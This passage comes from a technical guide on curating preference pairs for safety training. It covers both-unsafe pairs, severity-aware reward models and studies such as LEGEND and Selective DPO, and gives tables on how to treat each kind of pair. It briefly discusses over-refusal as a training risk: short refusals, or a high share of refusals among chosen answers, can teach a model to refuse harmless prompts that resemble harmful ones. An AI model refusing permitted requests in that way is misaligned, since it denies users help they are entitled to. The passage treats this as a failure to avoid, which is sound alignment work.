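Using only short refusals as replacements also risks teaching the model to refuse any prompt that sounds like the harmful ones. Where possible, the safe answer should address the legitimate part of the request, and the training data should include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

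### When it is worth ranking degrees of harm

One argument for keeping both-unsafe pairs is that a reward model trained only on mixed pairs may learn little about the difference between a minor breach and a serious one. A developer who uses the model to choose among several answers, or to decide which incidents to review first, needs it to distinguish between the two.

There is some evidence that it helps to train a reward model on how much safer one answer is than the other. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LEGEND*, had a model without safeguards produce harmful answers and refusals to the same questions. They averaged the differences between the model's internal representations of the two to get a direction that represents safety. They then measured how far apart the two answers in each training pair lay along this direction, sorted the distances into a few groups, and required the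 reward model to leave a larger gap between its scores when the distance was larger. This raised the reward model's accuracy by about 2%, and the win rate for harmlessness by about 10% when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

The method still gives every pair a winner, though, so it supports recording the size of the gap more than forcing a choice. Its safety direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so it may partly measure how much an answer sounds like a refusal. A phishing guide that opens with an apology would then look safer than it is.

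On general chat data, removing hard pairs has often helped. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times, then trained the final model only on the pairs with the lowest average loss. This method, called Selective DPO, raised win rates by 9% to 16% over plain DPO. Its six extra training runs on half the data take about three times the compute of one full run.

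Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, so most of them were probably not simple labelling errors. Larger models could also use more of the hard pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on 64% of the data, and one with 14 billion did best on 81%, so some of the hard pairs contain information that a small model can't use.

But the loss used to identify hard pairs measures how well a label fits the pattern in the rest of the dataset, not whether the two answers are nearly equal. If a judge consistently preferred polite answers, the models trained on each half would learn this preference too, and a label favouring the politer of two phishing guides would look easy. Selective DPO would keep that label and might discard a correct one that favours a ruder but less harmful answer, so it can't replace the audit.

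*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) also finds that pairs with a small difference in score make plain DPO worse, but argues for handling them differently instead of discarding them. It cites earlier work in which removing difficult pairs made models less truthful. *AIR* (2025) found that moderate gaps worked best. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points gave results 1.29 points better on average than pairs that differed by 1, and 5.42 points better than pairs that differed by 4 or more. It also recommends that the chosen answer itself have a high score, a condition that neither of two phishing guides could meet on a safety scale.

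The case for removing both-unsafe pairs is stronger for a chat model. The small-gap studies used general data, where the chosen answer is usually acceptable, and a developer who replaces the pairs can still use the harmful answers in the new ones. For a reward model that grades harm, it makes sense to keep both-unsafe pairs when people agree that one answer is worse. That model also needs plenty of mixed pairs, so that it scores even the mildest harmful answer below a refusal. Near-equal pairs should not have a winner in either dataset.

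### What to do with each kind of pair

The running example has 10,000 pairs. Suppose reviewers sort its both-safe and both-unsafe pairs as shown below. The numbers within those two groups are invented.

| Kind of pair | Number | Data for a chat model | Data for a reward model that grades harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, safe answer chosen | 1,800 | Keep | Keep |
| Both safe, one more helpful | 3,000 | Keep as a helpfulness label | Leave out |
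| Both safe, near-equal | 1,700 | Drop, soften or train as a tie | Train as a tie or leave out |
| Both unsafe, near-equal | 2,000 | Replace | Train as a tie or leave out |
| Both unsafe, people agree which is worse | 1,000 | Replace | Keep, with severity levels |
| Both unsafe, contested | 300 | Replace | Store the separate votes and clarify the rubric |
| Both unsafe, judge refused to compare | 200 | Replace | Send to another judge or to people |

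A developer who followed SafeDPO's rule without checking would also swap the roughly 394 pairs that the classifier in this example wrongly reports as reversed. About 170 of these swaps would put a different harmful answer in the "chosen" field. It is safer to check the reported pairs by hand and swap only those that are actually reversed.

For the chat model, the developer treats all four kinds of both-unsafe pair the same way, so a safety label for each answer is enough to find them. The developer can skip the swap tests, panels and human comparisons on those 3,500 pairs, and the money saved can help pay for the safe answers. The tests are worth running when someone wants to use the ranking itself.

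If the developer drops the near-equal safe pairs and builds one replacement pair from each both-unsafe pair, the chat model trains on 8,300 pairs, of which 5,300 (64%) are mixed. Building a replacement pair from each of the two harmful answers would raise the mixed share to 8,800 out of 11,800 (75%). Starting with one replacement is more cautious, because a higher share of refusals among the chosen answers could make the model refuse too much. The developer can add the second replacements if the model still complies with harmful requests.

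A later user may have a different purpose or a different safety policy, so the developer should keep the full history of each pair:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every verdict, with the answer order and the judge's probabilities | Measuring position bias and calculating soft labels |
| Separate codes for ties, abstentions, refusals and failed calls | Finding the pairs that need another judge |
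| Each panel member's vote, with the judge's name and instructions | Finding split votes and removing an unreliable judge |
| A safety label and severity level for each answer | Sorting the pairs again when the policy changes |
| The source of each answer, including replacements | Checking whether training rewards one model's style |
| The original label and the action taken | Undoing the decision |

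The usual three-part training record has no room for all this, so it should carry an identifier that links it to the full history.
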